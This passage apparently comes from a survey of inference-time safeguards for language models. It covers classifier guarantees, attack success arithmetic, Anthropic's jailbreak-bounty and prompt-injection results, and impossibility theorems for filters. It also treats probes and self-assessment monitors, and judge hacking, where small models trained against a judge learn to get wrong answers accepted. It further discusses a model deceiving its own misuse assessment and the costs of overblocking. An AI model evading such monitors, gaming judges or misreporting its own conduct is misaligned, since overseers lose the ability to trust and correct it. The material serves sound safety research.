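The method suits copyright because a model that has never seen a long passage is extremely unlikely to produce it. Harmful advice can be worded in many ways, and a trusted model may produce some of them by chance. In this example, neither version would limit the harm even at 20 nats, the smallest budget in the experiments. It is also much easier for a developer to keep particular novels out of the training data than to keep out all the facts a model could combine into dangerous advice.

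In tests with Llama 3.1 70B as the large model, the method closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the large model and the trusted one. At that level of protection, web searches supported 53% of the factual claims in its biographies, compared with 9% for the trusted model alone. The strict version gave a better tradeoff between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

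### The guarantees and their assumptions

The table uses the four meanings of "guarantee" from the beginning.

| Guarantee | Kind | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceGuard: total cost never exceeds the budget | Exclusion | The cost model recognises harm, and the system finds the optimal rule |
| Value filter: each response has at least a probability c of ending safely | Average bound; exclusion if safety is yes or no | The guide has the true value function, and some token always passes |
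| Value filter: limited changes to safe responses | Average bound on false alarms | The guide has the true value function |
| Conformal threshold: limited changes to safe responses | Calibration bound on false alarms | New safe responses are exchangeable with correctly labelled calibration ones |
| LARA: average harm stays within a limit | Average bound | The cost model is right, the system samples from the tilted distribution, and the price is accurate for future prompts |
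| Consensus sampling: harm at most R times the safe models' average | Worst-case bound | At least s models are safe on the prompt; frequent answers also require overlap |
| Consensus sampling without refusals | Worst-case bound plus a term with no proven limit | At least s models are safe, and they overlap enough to make the extra term small |
| Anchored Decoding: limited divergence from a trusted model | Worst-case bound on divergence | The trusted model makes the unwanted text extremely improbable |

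## What changes when someone attacks the classifier

An error rate measured on test data is an average over prompts, and an attacker has no reason to send typical ones. Suppose 1,000 prompts ask for the same dangerous information, and a guide always misses the harmful answer to 20 of them and always catches the answer to the other 980. Its false-pass rate is 2%. Someone who picks one of these prompts at random has a 2% chance of getting the information, but someone who has found one of the 20 gets it every time and can share the prompt.

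Retraining the guide to miss only 5 of the 1,000 lowers the false-pass rate to 0.5%. Attackers then have to search about four times as long, but once they find a prompt that gets past the guide, they can still reuse it and it will work every time.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

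1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The formula fits some measurements well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one language model, reports tests of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The tests mostly measure the model's own resistance, but the same arithmetic applies to a guide. An attacker using attacks from a fixed collection against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 9.6% of the time with 100, close to the 9.5% that the formula predicts.

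It fits badly when some tasks are much more vulnerable than others. In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks, and 7% of its attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. If every task had that rate, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 40. It broke 23, with an average success rate of about 12% on those. All 200 attempts failed on each of the other 17.

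Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts, because p rises as they go. On a lock with five dials of ten positions each, someone who guesses at random needs 100,000 attempts on average. If the lock shows which dials are right after each attempt, ten attempts are always enough. Token-level sampling similarly needs fewer draws because it keeps what already works instead of starting again.

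For this reason, Anthropic warns that tests with a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Single attempts from the fixed set succeeded against Mythos 5 only 0.1% of the time. When professional testers prepared injections for web-browsing tasks, 29.7% succeeded against the same model without extra safeguards. The tasks were different, so learning may explain only part of the gap. Anthropic's existing safeguards cut the rate to 6.5%, and updated safeguards cut it to zero. But Anthropic developed the update in response to these results, so the zero is weak evidence that the update would stop attacks designed to defeat it.

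### Which guarantees survive an attack

A bound that holds for every prompt also limits attackers who learn from earlier attempts. If the probability of harm is at most p whatever the prompt and whatever happened before, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most k × p. In the earlier example of consensus sampling, the chance of returning a flawed program was at most one in 100,000, so the chance of getting at least one from 1,000 requests is at most 1%.

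Once an attacker chooses the prompts, some of the guarantees described so far fail, and the others hold only within limits.

| Guarantee | Under attack | Assumption that fails or limit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A filter excludes listed strings | Holds | The same harm may be possible in other words |
| Refusing after one failed draft keeps harm below the false-pass rate | Fails | The false-pass rate on a chosen prompt can be far above the average |
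| Best-of-n makes a harmful response at most n times likelier | Holds | The base model's own rate of harm on the prompt may already be high |
| The value filter keeps a minimum chance of a safe ending | Holds only with true values | Attackers look for texts whose estimated values are wrong |
| A conformal threshold limits the error rate | Fails | Attack prompts are not exchangeable with calibration data |
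| LARA limits average harm | Fails | Attack prompts do not resemble the calibration prompts |
| Consensus sampling limits harm to R times the safe models' average | Holds while enough models stay safe | One prompt may make several models unsafe |
| Anchored Decoding limits divergence from a trusted model | Holds | The trusted model also reads the prompt, which may make the unwanted text likelier |
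| Domain certification caps each off-topic response | Holds | The cap covers each wording separately, not their total |

An attacker who finds one of the few cases the guide gets wrong can submit similar ones repeatedly, so the conformal threshold fails. The domain certificate still holds because its guide does not take the prompt as input.

Redrawing is especially vulnerable because an attacker can raise both the share of harmful drafts and the guide's false-pass rate on them. In the earlier example, unlimited redrawing released a harmful draft 68% of the time with a false-pass rate of only 2%.

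### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented defences in real use are Anthropic's, and most of the evidence comes from the company itself. They block responses or reroute requests instead of reweighting tokens. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. A language model wrote example requests and responses for each rule, and a program varied them by translation and rephrasing. The researchers used the results to train one classifier to read prompts and another to read responses.

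The response classifier is a *streaming* classifier, which estimates at every token whether the complete response will be harmful. The system stops the response as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold. This lets users read the answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check of the finished text. The training resembles FUDGE's, since every prefix gets the label of the whole text. Users may already have read part of a harmful response before it is stopped. In one test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, and for a time this looked like a successful attack on the classifier itself.

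Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. At a 4.4% success rate, someone drawing prompts at random from the test set would still need only about 23 on average to find one that worked.

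Human testers attacked a different system, a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants, offered rewards of up to $15,000, spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the low refusal rate was measured on a different classifier from the one human testers attacked.

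In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. If each success had been equally likely on any of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two would have been 0.7%. Learning by the attackers probably explains much of the delay, although Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day. Anthropic notes that the demo's automatic grader gave attackers faster feedback than they would normally have, and that in practice the company could have updated the classifiers during the week.

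The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a partial one would also reveal a worrying gap. Some attacks on the prototype did partly succeed. Of 113 reports, nine contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. An answer counted as substantive if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need help with nearly every step of making such a weapon. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is 0.6%. They acknowledge that real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. The calculation also overstates the protection if an attacker can find the missing steps elsewhere.

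### A cheap probe followed by a stronger classifier

The 2025 system judged prompts and responses separately, so it could miss harm that shows only when the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and the response together while the model is still writing. This used about 50% more compute than their version of the earlier design.

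To reduce the compute required, they built a *cascade*, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a heavier classifier. In their first cascade, the lightweight classifier used about a third as much compute as the heavier one, which handled about 10% of traffic. The total was about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the heavier classifier on everything.

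The final system's low-compute check is a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the base model already produces internally while generating text. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges went through.

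A cascade reduces false alarms but can increase false passes, because a harmful exchange gets through if either check misses it. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. Developers therefore set the first check to escalate freely. Cunningham and colleagues also average the two scores for escalated exchanges, giving the probe's score a weight of 0.55. On recorded attacks, the scores of the probe and the external classifier agreed less than those of two external classifiers did, so the probe added more new information than a second external classifier would have.

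Streaming required a change in training. In the dog example, the ideal score after "Put" is 0.5, because half of the continuations are harmful. Guided decoding needs that score, but a system that halts at 0.5 would also stop the harmless note. Cunningham and colleagues want the score to stay low until harm appears. Their training gives more weight to tokens that the probe scores higher for harm, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score even if the text later turns harmful.

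They also average the probe's output over 16 tokens during training, because every token could trigger a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering one, a 400-token response would have a 33% chance of being cut off.

The table compares the four designs they tested.

| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk findings | Attackers' queries | Findings per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
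|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their version of the 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation and that refusals fell by 87%. The 87% is the drop from the 0.38% refusal rate reported in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

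### One finding in 198,000 queries

A *high-risk finding* is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues report the number of high-risk findings per thousand queries that participants sent while looking for them. The final system had one in about 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand.

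This rate measures how hard the search was for these participants, not the probability that a harmful request succeeds. Once someone has found a working attack, their later requests may succeed almost every time. The rate also depends on how people search, since a participant who sends a thousand careless queries lowers it without making the system safer.

The result is encouraging, but an estimate based on one finding is too imprecise to establish that the final system is harder to break. If findings occurred at random at a constant rate, one finding would be consistent with a rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand queries, a range that includes the rate for the 2025 design. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would happen about 15% of the time. The target questions and rewards also changed between the tests.

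Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks on that system. The one high-risk finding took 30 hours, which is feasible for a single determined person. A record like this can mislead. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers either, but experts outside the programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

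A bound would have to cover attacks that nobody has tried. These tests show what particular people achieved with particular tools, rewards and amounts of time.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for several subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal by default but can choose to fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

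A fallback makes false alarms less costly, which justifies a stricter threshold. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage from a false pass and c the cost of a false alarm. If the weaker model cannot do the harm, flagging is worthwhile when

q × H > (1 − q) × c.

If a false pass does 1,000 times as much damage as a needless refusal, the system should flag any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused, and its answer is only a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, that threshold falls to 0.01%. This fallback doesn't help with false passes, because the full model still answers them.

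Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably innocent, and calls this a "safety margin". Suppose that clearly harmful requests get a harm score of at least 0.9, and an attack can lower the score by up to 0.3. A threshold of 0.7 would miss a request whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 would still block it. The lower threshold would also block every innocent request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The margin works only against attacks that shift the score by a limited amount, and no theorem guarantees such a limit.

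The cybersecurity safeguards use the same probe-and-classifier design. On a set of hacking tasks with no attempt at evasion, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 steps. An automated attacker that could rewind and retry after each block completed 5% of a set of short tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its normal safeguards. About 100,000 attempts in a public competition produced two single-task jailbreaks and no universal one. But participants couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a blocked conversation, and they attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5.

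The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made faster progress and had a jailbreak for single questions about hacking within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get an agent to carry out several malicious steps, though not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute cautioned that these times do not measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others.

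Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the model's return. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine programming work. The 99% figure does not cover new techniques that attackers may try.

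Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so it considered the case minor. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which captures differences that a count of findings leaves out. The scale covers how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover.

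Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. In the formula for repeated attempts, this means limiting the number of attempts, k, as well as the chance that each succeeds, p. If a provider closed an account after ten blocked requests, and each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed with only about 1% of accounts. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it also charges for some blocked requests, so some innocent users pay for false alarms.

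### The cost to legitimate users

Even when a system refuses very few exchanges, almost all of those refusals can be false alarms. A system with a 0.05% refusal rate refuses 50 of every 100,000 exchanges. If only one of those 100,000 is a real attack, at least 49 of the 50 refusals affect legitimate users.

Those users are not a random sample either. Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the classifiers at launch, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company had deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected outside testers' measurements. The fallback answered about 8% of the tasks in one general index, and the refusal rate was about 35% on a test of long tasks for agents. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy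 was 93% with the fallback and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The difference shows how much a fallback can reduce the harm from false alarms, at least on questions the weaker model can answer.

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85% in its tests. This mainly helps with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that a further update would reduce cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that customers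 wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

A better classifier cannot fully solve this problem, because a researcher and an attacker may send the same words. Anthropic therefore offers verified security professionals access with less blocking, and uses signals about an account's trustworthiness to reduce false alarms on other models. Verification and account signals change q in the inequality above. If a request from an unknown user has a 1% chance of being harmful, it should trigger a refusal at the 0.1% threshold. If verification makes harm 100 times less likely, the same request has a 0.01% chance and should go through.

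## Can a weaker classifier oversee a stronger model?

Most guides are much smaller than the models they judge, because a guide of the same size would add a lot of computation to every response. A small guide makes sense if judging a response takes less ability than writing it, which is often true. For example, a classifier that can't suggest a sensible way to deal with a barking dog can still recognise that poisoning the dog is harmful.

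### Where judging is easier than writing

The difference is greatest when a program can check the output. In the knapsack puzzle described earlier, finding the right numbers may take a very long search, but checking a choice takes only addition. Likewise, a proof checker can verify a formal proof it could not have found.

Some outputs are easier to judge than to produce, even without a mechanical check. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, to compare pairs of attempts at tasks in Terminal-Bench, where an AI agent works on the command line. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up a database query without changing its result. One attempt ran the slow original query for the full five minutes and compared its result with the new query's. The other created a new database and never made the comparison on the real one. Gemini identified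 the missing check, which is much easier than rewriting the query. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and across all the pairs Gemini chose the successful attempt between 73% and 78% of the time, depending on how finely it scored the attempts and how many evaluations it combined.

Judges do worse when spotting a mistake requires outside information, such as the source for a claim. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether language models could find errors planted in the work of research agents, which gather evidence and write reports. Several leading models found errors in the structure of an agent's tool use more easily than claims that the evidence did not support. The best model detected only 47.5% of the errors in final reports.

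### A proof that some filters must fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a fast filter outside the model cannot work for every possible model. Their theorem about filters that screen prompts has four premises:

1. The filter sees only text. Its developers can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter cannot read the model's weights or internal state.
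2. The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
3. Users can send a great many different innocent prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
4. Certain cryptographic puzzles exist that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation, however many processors they use.

Under these premises, for at least one model, there is a way to write prompts that produce harmful outputs and that no such filter can tell from innocent prompts.

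The second premise describes normal practice. A later version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), points out that the filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The third premise excludes trivial solutions, so the theorem does not apply to a bank chatbot that accepts only 200 approved questions. Nobody has proved the fourth premise, but cryptographers proposed such puzzles in 1996 and have since found ways to build them from several hard problems.

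How much faster counts as "significantly faster" depends on the puzzle. If the model takes *t* steps, the theorem typically covers filters that take at most *t* raised to some power below one. For a model that takes a trillion steps, a power of 0.9 limits the filter to about 63 billion steps, or one sixteenth as many, and a power of 0.5 limits it to a million. The theorem may therefore not apply to a filter that is only two or three times faster. Only sequential steps count, because extra processors do not help solve the puzzle sooner. A guide that answers with a single token is therefore at a disadvantage against a model that first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, even if the two are the same size.

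A guide that reads responses can still recognise a harmful answer to a disguised request if the model answers in plain words, so the prompt theorem alone does not rule out such guides. Ball and colleagues therefore prove another theorem, about filters that see both the prompt and the response. It assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, for instance because the harm appears only after someone acts on the output. Under this assumption, for every model there is a second model with a similar running time, and a measure of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones.

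This result holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. According to the 2026 version, an output filter fails when it is computationally weaker than the "downstream environment", meaning whoever or whatever uses the output. For example, an attacker can spend a week studying a text that a guide had to judge in a fraction of a second.

For the sampling methods in earlier sections, a guide in this position passes harmful and safe drafts at the same rate, so *f* equals *t*. The formula for the harmful share of released responses then gives

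h × f / (h × f + (1 − h) × f) = h.

Because the scores contain no information about harm, redrawing and best-of-n both produce the same share of harmful responses as the base model. Blocking reduces harm only by refusing safe responses at the same rate as harmful ones.

### Objections and replies

The models in these proofs are purpose-built, and no ordinary developer would set out to make one. Ball and colleagues reply that seemingly artificial weaknesses have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves exploited a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical to take more than $60 million. Ball and colleagues also argue that an outside body has to filter models whose internals it cannot inspect, so its filter should work for all of them, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. This argument is good for a regulator but weaker for a developer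 who needs to filter one model, because the theorem doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce a model like the one in the proof.

The experimental evidence does not settle the question. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a follow-up attack on commercial models, in which filters passed requests that the models could interpret but the filters could not. The 2026 version of the theorem paper, however, describes the same attack as defeating safety training inside the models. If that is right, the models interpreted the requests and carried them out anyway, so the attack is not evidence about a gap between a weak filter and a strong model. Ball and colleagues also ran small tests in which many known jailbreaks, and many of the resulting outputs, got past two open filters. Two of the three models were smaller than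 one of the filters, so a shortage of computing power in the filters cannot explain all of these misses.

The result also applies only to the worst case. Ball and colleagues state in the 2026 version that no external mechanism will work "in the worst case". A filter can still stop most accidental harm and most attacks by people who copy known methods. This is less reassuring for deliberate misuse, because a skilled attacker searches for the worst case.

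The strongest objection is that people can usually recognise the harms developers worry about. Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine, but reply that the consequences of an output become harder to judge as models grow more powerful. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. Instructions for making a weapon, by contrast, have to be clear enough for a person to follow, so a classifier can usually read them too. The exception is when the model cooperates with the attacker to disguise its text. Ball and colleagues prove that in this case even a prompt filter with much more computing time than the model can fail.

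They conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. That may be good advice, but it does not follow from the theorems. The prompt theorem shows that a guide with too little computation fails for some models. Neither theorem shows that an equal amount would be enough, and the output theorem suggests that it might not be. The theorems do rule out a worst-case guarantee, covering all models, for a guide that has to recognise harm from text alone. They leave room for methods such as consensus sampling, which assumes that some of the models are safe and does not need to recognise harm.

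### Who checks a guard as capable as the model?

Making the filter as powerful as the model would remove the second premise, but Ball and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma. If developers can make such a filter trustworthy, they could use it for the original task and discard the model. If they can't, they need another filter to check the first. Ball and colleagues direct this argument at a proposal by Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals and could monitor AI agents.

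Developers can benefit from a guard that they would not trust to do the model's job, because the guard has much less to do. A guard that returns only a score cannot write a harmful response or operate a computer. A harmful response gets through only if the model produces it and the guard misses it. Suppose the model produces one harmful response in 1,000 and the guard misses one harmful response in 100. If the failures are independent, one response in 100,000 is harmful and gets through.

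If the guard is a copy of the model, though, it may miss every one of those harmful responses, leaving the rate at one in 1,000. The same would happen if both systems had learned the same bad goal. The easiest way to get an equally capable guard is to build it from the same model or the same data, and that shared origin, not the equal capability, makes shared failures more likely.

### Reading the model's internal state

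The premise that the filter has access only to text does not hold for a monitor that reads the model's internal state. If the model has worked out what a disguised request means, its internal state must reflect that meaning in some way. The monitor may be able to detect the meaning there without working it out again.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested low-compute monitors of this kind on the Claude 3 Sonnet family in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. A linear probe, the weighted sum described in the previous section, performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. A copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, slightly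 outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size, while adding only one layer's worth of computation.

The way a probe combines its readings matters. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because dangerous content may be a tiny part of a long text. A better version gave each token a score and kept a running average,

new average = 0.5 × latest score + 0.5 × previous average,

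then used the highest value this average reached. Suppose that ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the others score 0.05. The plain average of the scores is about 0.06, whereas the running average reaches almost 0.90.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that what the large model has already learned helps these monitors generalise to unfamiliar attacks. The classifiers with one or a few retrained layers made larger errors on data like their training data than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test. If they are right, this kind of monitor could improve as the model does, without being made larger.

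Probes escape the theorem's premise, but no theorem guarantees that a harmful meaning will take a form that a weighted sum can detect. The tests covered only prompts, and the attack prompts came from people who had targeted other systems and did not know about the probes. A probe may also be easier to attack than a separate classifier because it is part of the model under attack. Determined attackers did test a probe in the cascade that Anthropic later deployed, with the encouraging but limited results described earlier.

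Internal monitoring cannot reveal a harm that the model has not identified. If neither the model nor anyone else can predict the harm a business plan will cause, the model's internal state contains no prediction of it for a probe to read.

### Letting the model assess itself

A developer can use the entire model as the judge instead of a small probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so Claude only has to read the instruction and write a few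 more tokens.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are based on the stronger classifier's verdicts, so they don't reflect harmful conversations that both systems missed.

As with refusals, most flags are false alarms when real misuse is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the 78% figure applies to all harmful conversations, only about one flag in 14 is correct, so reviewers need the priority scores.

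Self-assessment scales because the judge is always as capable as the model. A new model that understands a subtle request better can also assess it better, so nobody has to build a larger guard. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* makes the general point that detecting misuse is itself a capability. A 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, gives figures for four model sizes. At a fixed 1% false-positive rate, the share of violations found rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. The extra computation was under 2%. Detection also fell very little when the researchers left whole categories, such as cyberattacks or financial fraud, out of the training data.

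The method did much worse when it blocked conversations as they happened. According to the 凤凰网 report, blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages triggered a block and try something else. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background and groups the flags by organisation each day. If false flags occur independently, an innocent account with 20 conversations has only about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more, while an account with 20 harmful conversations will almost certainly get at least three correct flags. But the flags are not fully independent, since a toxicologist, for example, may ask about poisons every day and trigger the same mistake each time.

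All this depends on the model reporting honestly and competently, but it may not. Claude learned to write assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have inherited its blind spots. An attacker's prompt may also influence the assessment. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate filter is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. That isolation is only partial if the filter reads the same conversation, but the attacker still has to fool both systems with the same text.

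Self-assessment can still catch some successful attacks, because a model may comply with a request that it would call harmful if asked. But if the model is deliberately hiding something, it has as much reason to deceive in the assessment as in the response. Greater capability then helps it conceal harm as well as detect it. High detection rates on misuse by users are weak evidence about this case, because the model in those tests had no evident reason to protect the user.

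### When the judged model improves

Experiments with language models as judges show how oversight changes as tasks get harder and the models under review get better, though most concern correct answers rather than safety. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) paired five tool-using models with six judges. In all 30 pairs, the judges' agreement scores were lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the drop was about 1.5 times as large when the judges had no reference answer. On hard tasks without a reference, all six judges scored between 77% and 82% for four of the five models. This narrow range suggests that the tasks limited the scores and that switching between these judges would not have helped much.

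Judges can become less accurate when a different model writes the errors, even if the questions stay the same. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) asked seven judges to choose between a correct answer and one with a planted error. GPT-4o wrote the original errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote replacements for 200 of them. All seven judges did worse on Claude's versions, by an average of 17.8 points and in one case by 40. GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as equally subtle, but it may have been unable to detect what made the new ones harder. If so, a developer who uses an old model to check whether a test is still difficult enough would be falsely reassured. Comparing only two writers cannot show whether Claude's errors were harder because it is more capable or because its style is different.

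*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that older judges remain useful for predicting newer models' performance. It used models from one half-year to compare answers by models from the next, and based its predictions on the results. Choosing a different judge from the three strongest older models changed the prediction error much less than switching from comparing answers in pairs to scoring them one at a time.

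Ranking models requires less accuracy from a classifier than guiding decoding does. A classifier that is right in 60% of independent comparisons between two models will almost always identify the better one after 1,000 comparisons, because its errors average out. A classifier that guides decoding has to judge one response at a time, so 60% accuracy would offer little protection.

Training a model against a judge tests the judge more severely. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school math problems from GSM8K and rewarded them when a judge accepted their solutions. The judge received the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of the test problems before training.

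| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Every judge in the table was larger than the model it judged, but the model still learned in training to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Even the best judge came to accept nearly half of all wrong answers. It accepted one solution from the larger of the two trained models in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

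Wang asked whether the speed of this decline depends on the gap in capability or on the judge's own quality. If it depends on the gap, a judge much stronger than the model should last longer. But a 3-billion-parameter judge six times the size of its model failed 3.5 times sooner than a 7-billion-parameter judge about five times the size of its model. The larger judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and across all 12 pairs, better judges later accepted fewer of the wrong answers they had initially rejected.

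Twelve pairs are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one pair had a judge smaller than the model, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model is far more capable than its judge. It does show that a judge can be much larger than the model and still judge poorly, and that the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed widely.

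### Errors that similar models share

A model tends to judge answers poorly on questions it cannot answer well itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) first recorded which flawed answers a large model could improve without help. The same model then compared pairs of answers by a smaller model, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The large model was 15.5 points less accurate on questions where it had failed to improve an answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that models judged others' answers much more accurately on questions they had answered correctly themselves, but it raises the possibility that those questions were easier to judge.

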